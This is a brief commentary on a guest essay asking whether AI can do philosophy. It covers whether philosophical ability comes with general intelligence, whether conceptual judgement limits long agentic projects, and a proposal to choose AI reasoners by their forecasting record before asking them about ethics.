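In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that philosophical ability might arrive by default with general intelligence. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, but the general reasoning ability it produced also works on philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem. Training on code and science might produce a similarly general ability in AI. Bentham's Bulldog considers this a real possibility but doesn't claim it is likely.

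Strategic execution also seems to require some conceptual judgement. An agent running a long research project has to decide whether its question makes sense and whether an objection is serious enough to start again. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering and still produced papers that experts rejected. If weak judgement keeps causing long projects to fail, strategic execution can't get very far ahead of conceptual reasoning except where the goal is clear and progress is easy to check. Network attacks meet those conditions fairly well, so dangerous operations could be among the exceptions.

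Good reasoning might also fail to correct mistaken starting points. Someone with bad moral intuitions could make all of their beliefs consistent and still be wrong. The essay raises this objection itself and discusses a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that could partly address it. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask those systems about philosophy.

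The plan relies on methods that work well on verifiable questions also working well on conceptual ones. If they don't, the system with the best forecasting record might be no better than the others at ethics, yet its record would still give people a reason to trust its ethical judgments.
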